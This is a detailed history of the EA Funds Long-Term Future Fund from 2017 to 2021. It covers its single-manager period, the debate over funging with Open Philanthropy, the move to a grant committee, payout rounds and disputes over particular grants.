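# The EA Funds Long-Term Future Fund, 2017 to 2021

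## Setting up the fund under one manager, 2017 to 2018

The Long-Term Future Fund pooled donations and granted them to people and organisations working to improve humanity's long-run prospects, chiefly by making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe. It opened in February 2017 as one of four funds on EA Funds, a donation platform created by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). The platform has since replaced the fund with a Transformative AI Fund, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

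Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Part of the movement thinks the best opportunities are in protecting the far future, because most of the people who will ever live may live then. A catastrophe that ended civilisation would prevent all of those lives, and many effective altruists think one of the most likely causes is advanced AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The largest funder of work on this risk was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which was funded mostly by the foundation Good Ventures. Nick Beckstead, a program officer at Open Philanthropy who had trained as a philosopher, kept that job when he became the fund's sole manager. Most of the fund's problems in its first eighteen months came from his holding both roles.

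### How a donation reached a grantee

CEA proposed the platform on 8 February 2017 in *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017) and opened a trial version at the end of the month. Beckstead managed two funds, the Long-Term Future Fund and one for building the EA community. Elie Hassenfeld of the charity evaluator GiveWell managed the global health fund, and Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy managed the animal welfare fund.

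A donor chose on the website how to split a gift among the four funds, paid once and got a single tax receipt. The money then belonged to CEA, which set it aside until the manager recommended a grant. CEA's trustees had to approve the recommendation before CEA paid the recipient. Vaughan (2017), in *EA Funds beta launch*, compared this to a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity whose donor gives up ownership but keeps the right to advise on spending. In EA Funds, the manager had that right instead of the donor. CEA expected the arrangement to cut fees, but it required trust. If a manager resigned with money still in the fund, for instance, CEA would have to use its own discretion.

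A careful donor has to work out which problem matters most, which interventions make progress on it, which charities carry them out best, and which of those charities have a funding gap that nobody else will fill. Vaughan argued that donors should focus on the first question, where values and worldviews differ most, and leave the rest to someone who worked on it full time. The question about funding gaps is especially hard for outsiders because the answer depends on what other funders intend to do, much of which a program officer at the biggest funder already knows.

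Coordination was another attraction. Small donors have a reason to wait until everyone else has given, so that their money fills a gap that would otherwise stay open, but a charity can mistake the waiting for a lack of support. Small donors also tend to commit for about a year at a time, which makes it hard for a project's leaders to plan. A single large funder can talk to the few other large funders, ask recipients for more information and promise money over several years.

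CEA also pointed to Beckstead's record. He had advised a large private donor for several years through the EA Giving Group, a donor-advised fund. The group was an early funder of organisations such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Founders Pledge. The strength of this record was open to doubt. One commenter on the announcement approved of Beckstead's grants so far but thought the case for giving him wide discretion rested on shared values and judgement, and asked for evidence that the earlier grants had turned out well. The public list of those grants ranked recipients by grant size but gave no amounts or explanations.

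### The funging argument

Larks, a pseudonymous donor who also published annual reviews of AI safety charities, raised the main objection before the platform opened. Commenting on *Introducing the EA Funds*, Larks asked when the money would ever end up somewhere different, since the managers already directed a large grantmaker's money to the same causes. Larks thought an independent manager would have made sense, but giving to these funds seemed basically equivalent to making a donation to GiveWell or Open Philanthropy restricted to one cause.

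This worry is about funging. Suppose Open Philanthropy plans to give a charity $500,000 and the fund gives the same charity $100,000 first. Open Philanthropy may then cut its grant to $400,000. The charity would be no better off, and the fund's donors would in effect have added $100,000 to Open Philanthropy's reserves.

Vaughan accepted that this could happen but argued that it would still be a good result. The money returned to Open Philanthropy's reserves would eventually pay for one more grant at the very end of its spending, its "last dollar". Open Philanthropy's guess, which it described as very tentative and unstable, was that the last dollar would do more good than a gift to GiveWell's top charities. Carl Shulman, a researcher whose reasoning Vaughan borrowed, agreed. A donor who would otherwise have given to those charities could therefore expect to do more good through the fund,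 even in the worst case. The fund would do better still if its manager found grants that Open Philanthropy could not make, such as those to projects too risky for its reputation, projects too small or urgent for its approval process, or charities that already relied on it for as much of their budget as it would allow.

An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, collected examples of such gaps from Open Philanthropy's staff. The staff did not want to provide more than half the budget of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and one of them had wanted to give EA organisations larger grants than colleagues would agree to.

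Still, the reply could persuade only donors who doubted they could beat the last dollar themselves. It also said little about when Open Philanthropy would spend that dollar. Another commenter noted that Open Philanthropy had recently spent less than its budget, so adding to its money put donations "on the wrong side of a bottleneck". CEA conceded a related point within two months. In the platform's April update, EA Funds (2017) listed among its mistakes that the launch post had understated the risk. Open Philanthropy would probably give away its last dollar many decades later, which added a good deal of uncertainty that a gift to a GiveWell charity did not have. This matters more for AI than for most causes, because a donor who expects the critical period to come within a few decades has little use for money that may be spent after it.

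### The first grant

By that April update, donors had given the Long-Term Future Fund $118,342 and had signed up to give another $8,151 a month. CEA had planned a three-month trial, to be judged by recurring donations and feedback, and decided before it ended to continue the platform. The feedback was less clear on whether the funds did more good than the alternatives. Only 23 donors rated how likely that was, averaging 7.6 on a scale from 0 to 10.

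The fund had by then made one grant, of $14,838, to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a new nonprofit that gave administrative and technical support to researchers on existential risk. Its founder, Andrew Critch, had asked for $50,000. EA Funds' *March 2017* (2017) dates the payment to 21 March, three weeks after the launch, and the grant was all the money Beckstead had in the fund at the time. The EA Giving Group and a personal donor-advised fund supplied the rest. Beckstead thought the idea made sense, knew Critch and believed he could carry it out, and expected that it would be possible to see in a year or two how helpful BERI had been. He had not checked much whether someone else would have paid, because he saw himself as a natural first person to ask.

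This was the kind of grant the launch post had promised, small, early and dependent on knowing the founder. Funging was still a factor, but between pools of money Beckstead managed rather than with Open Philanthropy. If the fund had held $50,000 that day, the EA Giving Group might well have kept its share for something else.

### The dispute over idle money

The fund paid out nothing more for almost seventeen months. At the end of January 2018 Henry Stanley, who had donated through the platform, published *EA Funds hands out money very infrequently*, using balances from the platform's website. The Long-Term Future Fund held $348,167, or 95% of all the money it had received. CEA told Stanley that managers had wide discretion over timing and tended to make large, infrequent grants. It later confirmed that it held the money as cash.

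Stanley returned to the subject on 4 April and tried to estimate the cost of the delay. In a survey at the end of 2017, EA organisations had said they valued a donation 12% less, on average, if it arrived a year later. At that rate, holding $348,167 for a year would cost the recipients about $42,000 in value, while government bonds would have earned back between $3,500 and $7,000. Stanley was not sure the 12% was right, because he thought organisations backed by Open Philanthropy should not be so impatient. He asked for payouts about every three months, low-risk investments in the meantime and more openness about how much time the managers had.

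Beckstead answered with an update that month. He was a few months behind an unpublished schedule, and he promised to recommend grants that would use all the money by 1 July at the latest. After that he expected to make grants about once a year. He would not review unsolicited proposals for small new projects, because he lacked time to vet them and thought a badly chosen project could do harm, either by representing important ideas poorly or by continuing after it had failed and preventing a better project from taking its place. He referred such applicants to EA Grants, a CEA programme for small projects, which was closed to applications at the time.

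No announcement had come by July. On 23 July Evan Gaensbauer, a member of the EA community who had been asking CEA about the funds for months, published a long complaint. He pointed out that Bollard and Hassenfeld were also busy grantmakers, yet they made grants and answered donors. CEA's staff had twice predicted improvements that did not come on time. The fund's web page discouraged donors who preferred established organisations, because the manager would probably keep funding newer ones, but Beckstead now planned to support organisations he already knew. Gaensbauer wanted CEA to appoint more managers and advised donors to stop giving to either of Beckstead's funds until something changed.

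The $348,167 that Gaensbauer gave as the unspent money at the time of Stanley's April post was already on the website in January. Stanley's post repeated it to the dollar, along with unchanged balances for the other three funds. Gaensbauer's figure for "now", over $1 million, goes back to balances that CEA published for the end of March, so the dates do not support Gaensbauer's view that the difference was growth over the last several months. Part of the increase was cryptocurrency, after the boom of late 2017. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2018) explained in an August post that the March balances also included donations that people had reported but not yet paid, and that a number of large ones came from people who were only trying out the website. The $917,002 that Beckstead paid out that summer, emptying the fund, is probably the best measure of what it held.

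Beckstead replied to Gaensbauer that he had just recommended grants that would use up all the fund's money. He had made few until then because most of the grants he wanted to make could go through Open Philanthropy, which had more money to direct. He conceded that "likely" was too strong on the web page, where he had meant to warn donors that he *might* fund new organisations. Gaensbauer accepted that Beckstead had acted in good faith and blamed CEA for letting the misunderstanding stand. CEA admitted that it had moved staff from EA Funds to other projects early in 2018 and regretted not saying so openly.

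### The final grants

The grants were paid out on 15 August 2018. Beckstead chose the grants for his two funds together and wrote one explanation for both, which appears in EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018). The Long-Term Future Fund's grants went to four organisations.

| Recipient | Main work | Grant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Technical research on AI safety | $488,994 | 53% |
| Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | Workshops on reasoning | $174,021 | 19% |
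| CEA | Building the EA community | $162,537 | 18% |
| 80,000 Hours | Careers advice | $91,450 | 10% |

The community fund added $56,061 for CEA and $75,818 for 80,000 Hours, and gave $393,939 to Founders Pledge.

Beckstead suggested that the recipients spend the money on saving their employees' time or making them more productive, for example by subsidising childcare or better electronics. He thought that their work was much less short of funding than it used to be, and that such spending would better reflect the value of their staff's time. They could also raise salaries or spend the money on something else they thought better. The grants were roughly proportional to the number of staff at each organisation, with somewhat more for MIRI because donors had favoured the Long-Term Future Fund over the community fund. MIRI confirmed in its summer update that the grant was mainly for efficiency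 and productivity. It also announced $1.02 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor, which fits Beckstead's view that money was no longer the main constraint.

A formula based on headcount needs little investigation, but it does not account for which organisation would do most with another dollar. Beckstead also excluded universities because he thought their rules would prevent this sort of spending. The head of operations at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute agreed, saying that Oxford could not pay for employees' childcare directly or raise their salaries outside its standard scale. A philosopher of science objected that a grant could instead relieve researchers of teaching, which takes up far more of their time. That seems a fair objection to excluding all universities, though not to the grants Beckstead made.

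CEA's own grant was for a new project to expand academic research on global priorities, especially on questions about the long-term future. It also involved a conflict of interest, because Beckstead, who recommended the grant, was a trustee of CEA, and CEA's trustees had to approve every grant. CEA had disclosed his trusteeship from the first announcement and regarded openness about it as the main safeguard. But in that disclosure CEA described itself as a possible recipient of money from the community fund, and almost three quarters of what it received came from the Long-Term Future Fund.

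### Why Beckstead stepped down

CEA announced Beckstead's departure in its August post. He wrote there that the original idea was for him to use the fund for grants he wanted to make but could not make through Open Philanthropy, and that this would take little extra time. He had found fewer such grants than he expected, partly because Open Philanthropy's spending in these areas had grown faster than he foresaw.

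Larks had been right on the main point. The case for the fund at launch was that it would make grants Open Philanthropy could not, or, if there were none, do at least as much good as Open Philanthropy's last dollar. After eighteen months, the grant to BERI was the only clear example of such a grant. Open Philanthropy already supported the final recipients, and Beckstead gave his opinion of each only by linking to Open Philanthropy's writeups. A forum commenter found that since the launch Beckstead had also handled Open Philanthropy grants of $3.75 million to MIRI and $2.7 million to CEA.

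The fund did not entirely duplicate Open Philanthropy's work, however. Beckstead had wanted Open Philanthropy to make larger grants in these areas and had failed to get them, which he said was a large part of the reason for his final choices. If Open Philanthropy kept its own grants at the size it had settled on, the fund's money increased what the charities received instead of flowing back into the reserves. But in that case the last dollar no longer guaranteed a minimum value for donations, because donors were backing Beckstead's judgement against that of his colleagues, who had declined to spend more on the same organisations. The Centre for Effective Altruism also weakened its original claim. It still recommended the funds to people who wanted to save time, but it now thought that donors closely involved in the community might well do better on their own, particularly if they knew of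 an early-stage project through their own contacts.

Beckstead could have spent more time looking for other grants, but thought his time was better spent at Open Philanthropy. He had told CEA in April that he was interested in leaving, and the search for successors began in late May. Donors who read his July reply to Gaensbauer learned only that a manager with more time was "under consideration". In the August statement, he argued that the fund needed managers who could not make most of their grants by other means and who would find the fund worth serious attention. New managers would also bring a wider range of views and could build their own track records. CEA looked for people who could make grants at least about twice a year, and a committee took over in October 2018.

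## Choosing grants by committee, 2018 to 2021

Beckstead had too little time for the fund and many other ways to make the grants he wanted, so CEA appointed a committee. CEA argued in its October 2018 announcement that a team would put more work into finding and vetting each grant, hear of more projects through its members' separate contacts, and have more capacity to explain its decisions. More people would also learn how to make grants. The committee would make grants three times a year. CEA treated the change as a pilot and left Elie Hassenfeld in sole charge of the global health fund as "something of a control group". One commenter wanted CEA to recognise that the community had long foreseen most of the problems that led to the change, and CEA agreed that donors' feedback had inspired much of the new design.

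### The committee

Matt Fallshaw, the first chair, was an entrepreneur who had helped develop the original LessWrong and EA Forum websites. He divided his time between Melbourne and MIRI in Berkeley. The other members were Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy; Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI; Matt Wage, a long-standing donor who gave from his own earnings; and Alex Zhu, who had co-founded a software company. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser, alongside Jonas Vollmer of the EA Foundation.

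The Long-Term Future Fund took questions from donors on 20 December 2018, three weeks after its first grants. Habryka expected to spend three or four hours a week on the fund, rising to about fifteen in the busiest periods. One donor calculated that if the five managers averaged 150 hours a year each, at $300 an hour, their time would be worth about $225,000 a year, perhaps a quarter of what the fund gave away. The managers were volunteers, so donations did not pay for this time, which came out of their other work.

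One of the managers had called the committee an "expert team", and a donor also asked what made its members as good at this job as someone with a doctorate in AI, biosecurity or nuclear security. Elsewhere in the session, the managers argued that they could judge people and plans. They assessed organisations by their past research and the quality of their staff. Habryka compared his approach to that of a start-up investor, who asks whether a company's plan will work rather than scoring it on a fixed rubric.

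That is a reasonable answer for an events organiser or a video maker, but a weaker one for technical research, and Habryka more or less admitted this the following spring. He recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on how to stop AI systems from causing large side effects, but doubted that the research direction would lead to much. He wrote that he did not spend enough time on the field to put great weight on his own view, and was mostly deferring to researchers he trusted. In 2020 the fund looked for managers with strong backgrounds in AI safety and strategy research. The Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) introduced two, who had each served a trial round. Adam Gleave was a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and Asya Bergal was a researcher at AI Impacts, a nonprofit that studies how AI is likely to develop.

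By then members of the original team had begun to leave. Wage replaced Fallshaw as chair in 2019, and Zhu left early in 2020. Habryka thought this a great loss, because he saw the fund coming under pressure to make safer grants and Zhu had pushed for riskier ones. Toner and Wage were still on the committee in early December 2020 but had left by the next round, which the fund paid out in April 2021 with Bergal as chair. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) named only Bergal, Gleave and Habryka as regular managers. Habryka was the only founding member left, and he had cut his hours in 2020. The committee filled the gap with temporary "guest managers": Daniel Eth, Evan Hubinger and Ozzie Gooen in the spring, then Luisa Rodriguez in the summer.

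### From application to payment

Most grants began with an open call for applications. In 2018 Habryka expected that a large part of the managers' work would be encouraging people to start particular projects, but that mostly did not happen. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) he explained that he could do little more than choose among applicants. He had criticisms of almost every project he recommended, and backed some because nobody else had proposed anything similar. He still thought the grants were a much better use of money than the usual alternatives, though he estimated that the round was very roughly 25% less cost-effective than the previous one.

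One manager usually took the lead on an application. That manager read the applicant's earlier work, sometimes talked to them, and very often asked trusted people for references. Managers checked less when the sum was small. In April 2019, Habryka felt least sure of a $10,000 grant for Orpheus Lummis to study AI techniques and safety before a doctorate. He would have talked to Lummis at greater length with slightly more time, but he accepted this because the grant was the smallest of the round and unlikely to do harm.

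The managers then voted. In 2019 they combined independent votes with discussion until they reached a consensus. By December 2020, when the fund held its second public question session (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020), each manager scored an application from −5 to +5, where 0 meant no impact, and the fund paid for those that averaged at least 2.5. Unlike a simple count of supporters, the average reflects how strongly managers feel. Suppose five managers give scores of 5, 4, 2, 1 and 1. The average is 2.6 and the grant goes ahead, although three of the five scored it below 2.5. Scores of 5, 4, 4, 2 and −3 average 2.4, so one strong objection blocks a grant that three managers clearly wanted. The committee hoped to learn whether the fund should go further and pay for anything that excites a single manager by looking back at grants on which the scores had diverged, but it had not yet done so.

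CEA still had to approve each grant, and it sometimes refused. It checked that a charity could lawfully make the payment and that the grant fell within the fund's scope. It also required grantees to report how they had spent the money.

The clearest case is Lauren Lee's request for $20,000 to work on preventing burnout and raising productivity in the EA and existential-risk communities. The committee recommended the grant in April 2019, but CEA rejected it because it did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. Lee revised the proposal and the committee recommended it again in the next round. CEA rejected it again, this time because it considered the work outside the fund's historical scope. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), a private donor who knew of the application then funded it personally.

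The second refusal is harder to understand than the first. In the same round, CEA paid Lynette Bye $23,000 to coach effective altruists on productivity, and three months later it paid Damon Pourtahmaseb-Sasi, a therapist, $40,000 to treat and coach people working on the long-term future. Lee's revised plan may have differed from these in some important way, but "historical scope" does not obviously separate them. After CEA refused, the donor paid for the project instead, and could find Lee because the committee had already done the vetting.

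Referring grants to private donors later became routine. The fund referred two grants totaling $120,000 in the spring of 2021 and two more totaling $110,000 later that year. One of the later two was $60,000 for Peter Hartree, formerly of 80,000 Hours, to spend six months on independent study and a few projects. Habryka explained that it is sometimes hard to prove that independent study has a public benefit.

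### The first two rounds

The committee rushed its first round so that donors could see some grants before the end-of-year giving season. More than 50 small projects applied. The managers judged that about $250,000 of the requests were worth funding, but they had only about $120,000 and did not have time to examine every promising application. They paid out $95,500. MIRI received $40,000, and Ought, a nonprofit testing alignment ideas in real applications, received $10,000. The rest went to a summer school on AI safety, an online forecasting community and a one-day meeting held alongside a large machine learning conference.

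In the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018), the managers used this experience to estimate how much they could spend. They expected a similar level of applications every three months and estimated the total for small projects at about $800,000 a year, somewhat less than four times $250,000. They also assumed that small projects should get 40% of the money and established organisations 60%, which brought the overall total to $2 million a year.

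The fund granted $1.76 million in 2019, so the guess about the total was fair, but the guess about the split was wrong. If CFAR, MIRI and Ought count as the established organisations, they received about 14% of the 2019 money. The committee recommended another $150,000 for CFAR that August, but the fund did not pay it.

The second round was nine times as large as the first because the fund received an unexpected donation of about $715,000. Applications had been open for about a month when the donation arrived, and the managers reopened the call for another two weeks. They then made 21 grants totaling $875,150. CFAR received $150,000, and MIRI and Ought received $50,000 each. The other 18 grants ranged from $10,000 to $70,000 and averaged about $35,000.

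| Round | Payout date | Total | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | 30 November 2018 | $95,500 | 5 |
| April 2019 | 21 March 2019 | $875,150 | 21 |
| August 2019 | 31 August 2019 | $415,697 | 13 |
| November 2019 | 22 November 2019 | $466,000 | 15 |
| April 2020 | 15 April 2020 | $488,350 | 12 |
| September 2020 | 4 September 2020 | $394,200 | 12 |
| November 2020 | 29 November 2020 | $505,000 | 11 |
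| May 2021 | 2 April 2021 | $1,650,795 | 27 |
| July 2021 | July 2021 | $982,469 | 18 |
| December 2021 | July to December 2021 | $2,081,577 | 34 |

Some of these figures are uncertain. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) gives a headline total of $488,350, but the twelve grants it lists add up to $552,900. The headline total fits better with the fund's later statement that it spent $1.4 million in 2020. The November 2020 total includes several grants at their maximum value. For the last round, the fund also published a total that was $42,000 higher.

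By these figures, the committee made 168 grants worth just under $8 million, with almost 60% of the money granted in 2021. It did not keep to the months CEA had planned, but it held three rounds a year, a clear improvement on the seventeen months in which Beckstead paid out nothing. The average grant grew from about $36,000 in 2019 to about $60,000 in 2021.

### What the money paid for

Grants to organisations were a minority but included some of the largest. MIRI received another $100,000 in 2020. AI Impacts received $75,000, about a fifth of its budget. Gleave described this grant as an attempt to pay a "fair share" alongside other donors. In July 2021 the fund gave $177,000 to set up the Centre for the Governance of AI, until then part of Oxford University, as an independent nonprofit.

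Grants to independent researchers were closer to the fund's core work. John Wentworth, who was developing a general theory of how simple, high-level descriptions of the world arise from complicated details, received $30,000 in November 2019. Habryka (2019) recommended the grant largely because several leading researchers had engaged with Wentworth's posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety. The fund gave him another $35,000 in 2021, after four of the six managers gave his application the highest possible score. Vanessa Kosoy received $100,000 in November 2020 for a mathematical theory of how advanced AI could be aligned with human goals. In the fund's *November 2020* (2020), Habryka called it the grant he was most excited about that round, but admitted that he had not fully understood the research and had relied on references.

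A third group of grants paid for people's time to learn. Stag Lynn received $23,000 in August 2019 to spend a year improving technical skills, and Joar Skalse received $10,000 to study machine learning. Later the fund paid for whole doctorates, including Amon Elders's, for which it granted $250,000 in 2021. Gleave was wary of these grants because good candidates can usually get a university or government to pay, so a small fund's applicants are disproportionately people other funders have rejected. He made an exception for Elders, who had five offers but was ineligible for most of the usual scholarships.

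Gleave also tried to estimate the price of each extra productive hour the fund would get by topping up the income of students who already had a place. Managers rarely wrote down what the fund was buying and at what price. Gleave guessed that an extra $20,000 a year would give a student two to eight more productive hours a week, by paying for things like cleaning and a decent home office. That works out to $50 to $200 an hour. For an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time, he would be very keen to pay $50, would still lean towards paying $100, and would lean against paying $200. He thought a particular student's ability could raise or lower these limits by a factor of four.

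AI Safety Camp, which puts aspiring researchers into small teams to work on a concrete question for several weeks, received four grants between 2019 and 2021, totaling $180,000. Robert Miles received $39,000 in 2019 and $60,000 in 2020 to make videos explaining AI safety. The fund also supported forecasting from the start. It gave $70,000 and then $65,000 to the prediction platform Metaculus. In 2021 it put $200,000 towards a tournament on existential risks that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on forecasting accuracy, ran with two colleagues. Another donor paid the remaining $372,000.

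A donor who went through the fund's grants in December 2020 found that AI had received more than half of all the money it had ever granted, and about 19 times as much as pandemics, which had received $114,000 in five grants. Vollmer, who by then ran EA Funds, replied that few people applied with projects on pandemics. Gleave was about equally excited by further work on either risk, so the imbalance reflected the applications more than his preferences. The donor still thought the fund should seek out biosecurity projects if it really wanted them.

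### Between small donors and large funders

The managers explained more clearly than Beckstead what the fund could do that Open Philanthropy could not. Habryka said in December 2020 that Open Philanthropy very rarely made grants below about $300,000. Most of the fund's grants were between $10,000 and $50,000. Vetting a $20,000 request can take nearly as long as vetting a much larger one, so a big funder short of staff has good reason to skip small requests. For ordinary donors, the obstacle was that gifts to individuals are usually not tax-deductible. CEA was legally set up to make such grants, and the managers knew enough people to get references quickly.

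The same arrangement limited how far the fund could support successful projects. Habryka did not think the committee could evaluate an organisation well enough to justify giving it $500,000 or $1 million every year, and three organisations at $500,000 each would have used up almost the whole budget. He wanted the fund to act like an early investor, with larger funders taking over later. Gleave saw grants to individuals as a way to support researchers until organisations had room for them. He estimated that safety organisations could grow by only 10% to 30% a year without neglecting their new staff, and there were more talented people than places. He expected that most researchers would eventually do better work inside an organisation. Some of his colleagues worried more about bad incentives in established institutions and were happier to fund people working independently.

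By 2021 the niche was less distinct. The fund gave Andrei Alexandru $27,645 for a master's degree in machine learning, after Open Philanthropy had already funded him to study AI on his own. Another grant that year topped up an Open Philanthropy grant for three months of learning. Bergal, the fund's chair, had joined Open Philanthropy by the time of the report on the July round. This meant the chair again worked for the largest funder in the field, but was now one of several managers.

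The fund also needed more money than its small donors were giving. In December 2020 it had about $315,000 left and had received about $1.2 million in donations that year. Bergal's committee then expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million in 2021, and applied for up to $1.5 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises a few wealthy donors. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported in *July 2021* that the application brought in $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) listed a further $1,417,000 from Tallinn. Together the two gifts equalled 44% of what the Long-Term Future Fund granted that year, although the second came too late to pay for most of those grants.

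Habryka was one of the six advisers on the second gift. Their process favoured applicants that at least one adviser was excited about, so his opinion could have counted for a lot unless he recused himself.

The problem of funging returned when the fund took money from a funder that supported the same people, and in one case the managers dealt with it by contract. They wanted to give $200,000 to David Krueger, who was starting an AI safety group at Cambridge, and thought the Survival and Flourishing Fund would probably want to support him too. The two funds agreed that the first $120,000 of anything the Survival and Flourishing Fund decided to give Krueger would go to the Long-Term Future Fund instead. Otherwise, the Long-Term Future Fund would have paid the full cost because it decided first.

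Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported in *December 2021* that the fund had received two large grants from institutional funders at the end of the year. By then the committee was approving 54% of applications that passed an initial screening. Bergal guessed that smaller donors could no longer support grantmaking on this scale, and that the fund would rely mainly on larger ones from then on.

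## Explaining the grants in public

Before the committee's second round, donors learned little about why the fund made a particular grant. Beckstead had mostly linked to what Open Philanthropy had already written about his recipients. In April 2019 the managers published a writeup for each of their 23 recommendations, including the two that CEA did not fund, and Oliver Habryka wrote 15 of them.

The other managers wrote briefly about their grants. Matt Wage explained a $40,000 grant to Shahar Avin, who worked on AI strategy, in two sentences. He wrote that the money would help Avin hire a research assistant, and that the managers thought well of Avin's earlier work and had heard recommendations from people they trusted. Habryka's longest writeups, on MIRI, CFAR and a gift of books, were each around a thousand words.

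In the Long-Term Future Fund's report, Habryka wrote that there were more publicly defensible arguments for some of his grants than the ones he gave. He had tried to explain what actually persuaded him, along with his biggest doubts, and apologised that the result would sometimes be hard to follow. He thought funders in effective altruism gave too little feedback, and he wanted readers to be able to predict his later decisions. An announcement that gives only the best argument for a grant doesn't help readers much with such predictions, because the funder may have decided for some other reason.

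Ben Pace, a colleague of Habryka's at LessWrong, discussed the grants with him and drafted about half of Habryka's writeups. The two then revised the drafts until they matched what Habryka thought.

### Reasons and doubts in four cases

The fund gave Alex Turner $30,000 to free him from teaching for one or more terms of his doctorate. He had proposed a way to measure how much an AI system changes its surroundings, so that, for example, a machine built to make paperclips would stop at a few thousand. Habryka had doubts about this research but wanted to reward the way Turner had entered the field. Turner had worked through mathematics textbooks and reviewed them in public, started on open problems before covering all the standard background, and published his ideas early to get feedback.

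Habryka asked readers not to take Turner's grant as an endorsement of research on impact measures. He worried about drawing attention away from better approaches, and would have refused the grant or made it smaller without the support of other researchers he trusted. A more conventional writeup could have mentioned only Turner's collaboration with DeepMind, which would have been accurate, but other donors might have read it as support for impact measures. Habryka explained how he had decided, but readers could not check his account because he did not name the researchers he deferred to.

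MIRI received only $50,000 despite high praise. Habryka compared its attempt to develop a basic theory of intelligent agents to the theoretical work of Turing, Shannon and von Neumann. He was impressed by a MIRI algorithm that learns reasonable probabilities for mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. He also trusted the staff because they had worked on AI safety when it brought neither money nor status. But MIRI's finances were solid, and he thought another dollar would do less good there than elsewhere.

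Under the usual reasoning about room for more funding, a donor supports an organisation until extra money stops being very useful to it, then moves on to the next. Habryka was not sure this was right. He expected a few projects to do far more good than the rest, and he thought much of the difference came from things that stay the same as a project grows, such as its core staff and its choice of problem. If the best organisation does ten times as much good with a dollar as an average one, its returns would have to fall by 90% before the next dollar did as much good at the average organisation. On this view, donors should give much more to the organisations they think are best and worry less about funding gaps.

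Habryka then gave three reasons for caution. The argument only helps a donor who can tell which organisations are the best, and he had trouble judging how uncertain he was about that. If a donor cannot tell until an organisation has worked for years, it makes sense to support many of them and learn from the results. Large sums can also cause an organisation to hire too fast, or attract people mainly interested in the money. He ended up "confused about the marginal value of giving MIRI more money" and promised to think about it before the next round. The $50,000 grant followed the conventional rule, but donors who found the other argument more convincing now had a reason to give to MIRI directly.

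CFAR's $150,000 was the largest grant of the round, although Habryka thought the organisation might be in decline. He credited its introductory workshops with bringing people into work on existential risk, making some of them more effective, and spreading good habits of argument. One such habit was "double crux", in which two people who disagree look for a more basic question whose answer would change both their minds. But all of CFAR's founding staff had left, along with many other early employees. The remaining staff seemed less interested in the introductory workshops, which Habryka thought were among CFAR's best ways of having a large impact. He also thought these staff cared more about personal productivity and less about finding the truth.

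Habryka recommended the grant mainly because he thought that without it CFAR might have to dismiss much of its staff, which it could not undo. CFAR had skipped its autumn fundraiser because it thought it should first investigate mistakes it had made with a panel it set up to handle disputes in the community. A commenter asked why he had not made the grant smaller or attached conditions. Habryka replied that changes that look easy from outside are often hard for good reasons, and that conditions encourage an organisation to do the minimum and to be less open about it.

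Habryka had hoped to reach a more confident opinion by the next round, but he was still confused in August. The Long-Term Future Fund's (2019) report on that round included another long writeup on CFAR, although a private donor had by then offered to pay the second $150,000. Habryka contrasted CFAR with the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys and distributes bednets, so a donor can predict what it will do and check whether it did. CFAR had no single measure of success and left much to its staff's discretion, so supporting it meant trusting their judgement. Habryka did trust it, partly because he had made some of his own best decisions at CFAR's events, but he expected that this would not convince anyone else.

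Alex Zhu's three grants relied even more plainly on trust. Each was $30,000 for what he called deconfusion research, which tries to clarify the basic concepts of AI safety before anyone builds on them. Nikhil Kunapuli looked for lessons in how living things try out new forms without destroying their ecosystems. Anand Srinivasan wanted to prove what a given AI system can and cannot represent internally. David Girardo used several branches of mathematics to study how abstractions build on one another. Zhu described each project and justified all three in almost the same way. He found the research directions promising, and he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked to the grantee.

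A MIRI researcher had also recommended Girardo, and Zhu said that researchers at MIRI would assess the quality of all three people's work. That was a real check, but it came after the fund had paid, and from an organisation that favoured this kind of theory. Zhu expressed no doubts about any of the three, so a sceptical donor could learn more from Habryka's reservations about Turner than from Zhu's praise.

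### The dispute over the book grant

A $28,000 grant for Mikhail Yagudin to give away copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* drew some of the most detailed objections. The book is a long work of fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist. The copies were for about 650 participants in two mathematics competitions for school students, the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad. The grant came to about $43 per participant, for a set of four hardback volumes.

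Habryka divided the case into three questions. The first was how the book affects its readers. He wrote that it had led a substantial number of the community's top people to join, including some of the fund's grantees and managers. He thought it taught scientific reasoning unusually well, because the reader watches characters form hypotheses, test them and reject them. The second was whether olympiad participants were the right readers. He considered them exceptionally able, and young enough not to have settled on a university or career. Because many were minors, he was glad that the organisers, who had experience protecting them, would hand out the books. The third was whether the team could do the job. He did not know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of the team, and he called this the weakest link. He was reassured that Yagudin was working with people who had run similar projects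 successfully.

In the forum comments, one critic argued that the grant fell short of the standard of evidence that effective altruists expect of other charities. The critic said that books about effective altruism were a cheaper and more relevant way to bring students into the movement, that a link to a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer was free, and that olympiad contestants hardly needed to be taught reasoning. The critic also feared that newcomers who saw the grant would lose faith in the whole movement. Others thought that some students would dislike the book and think worse of the community, or that its 2,000 pages would put them off reading any of it.

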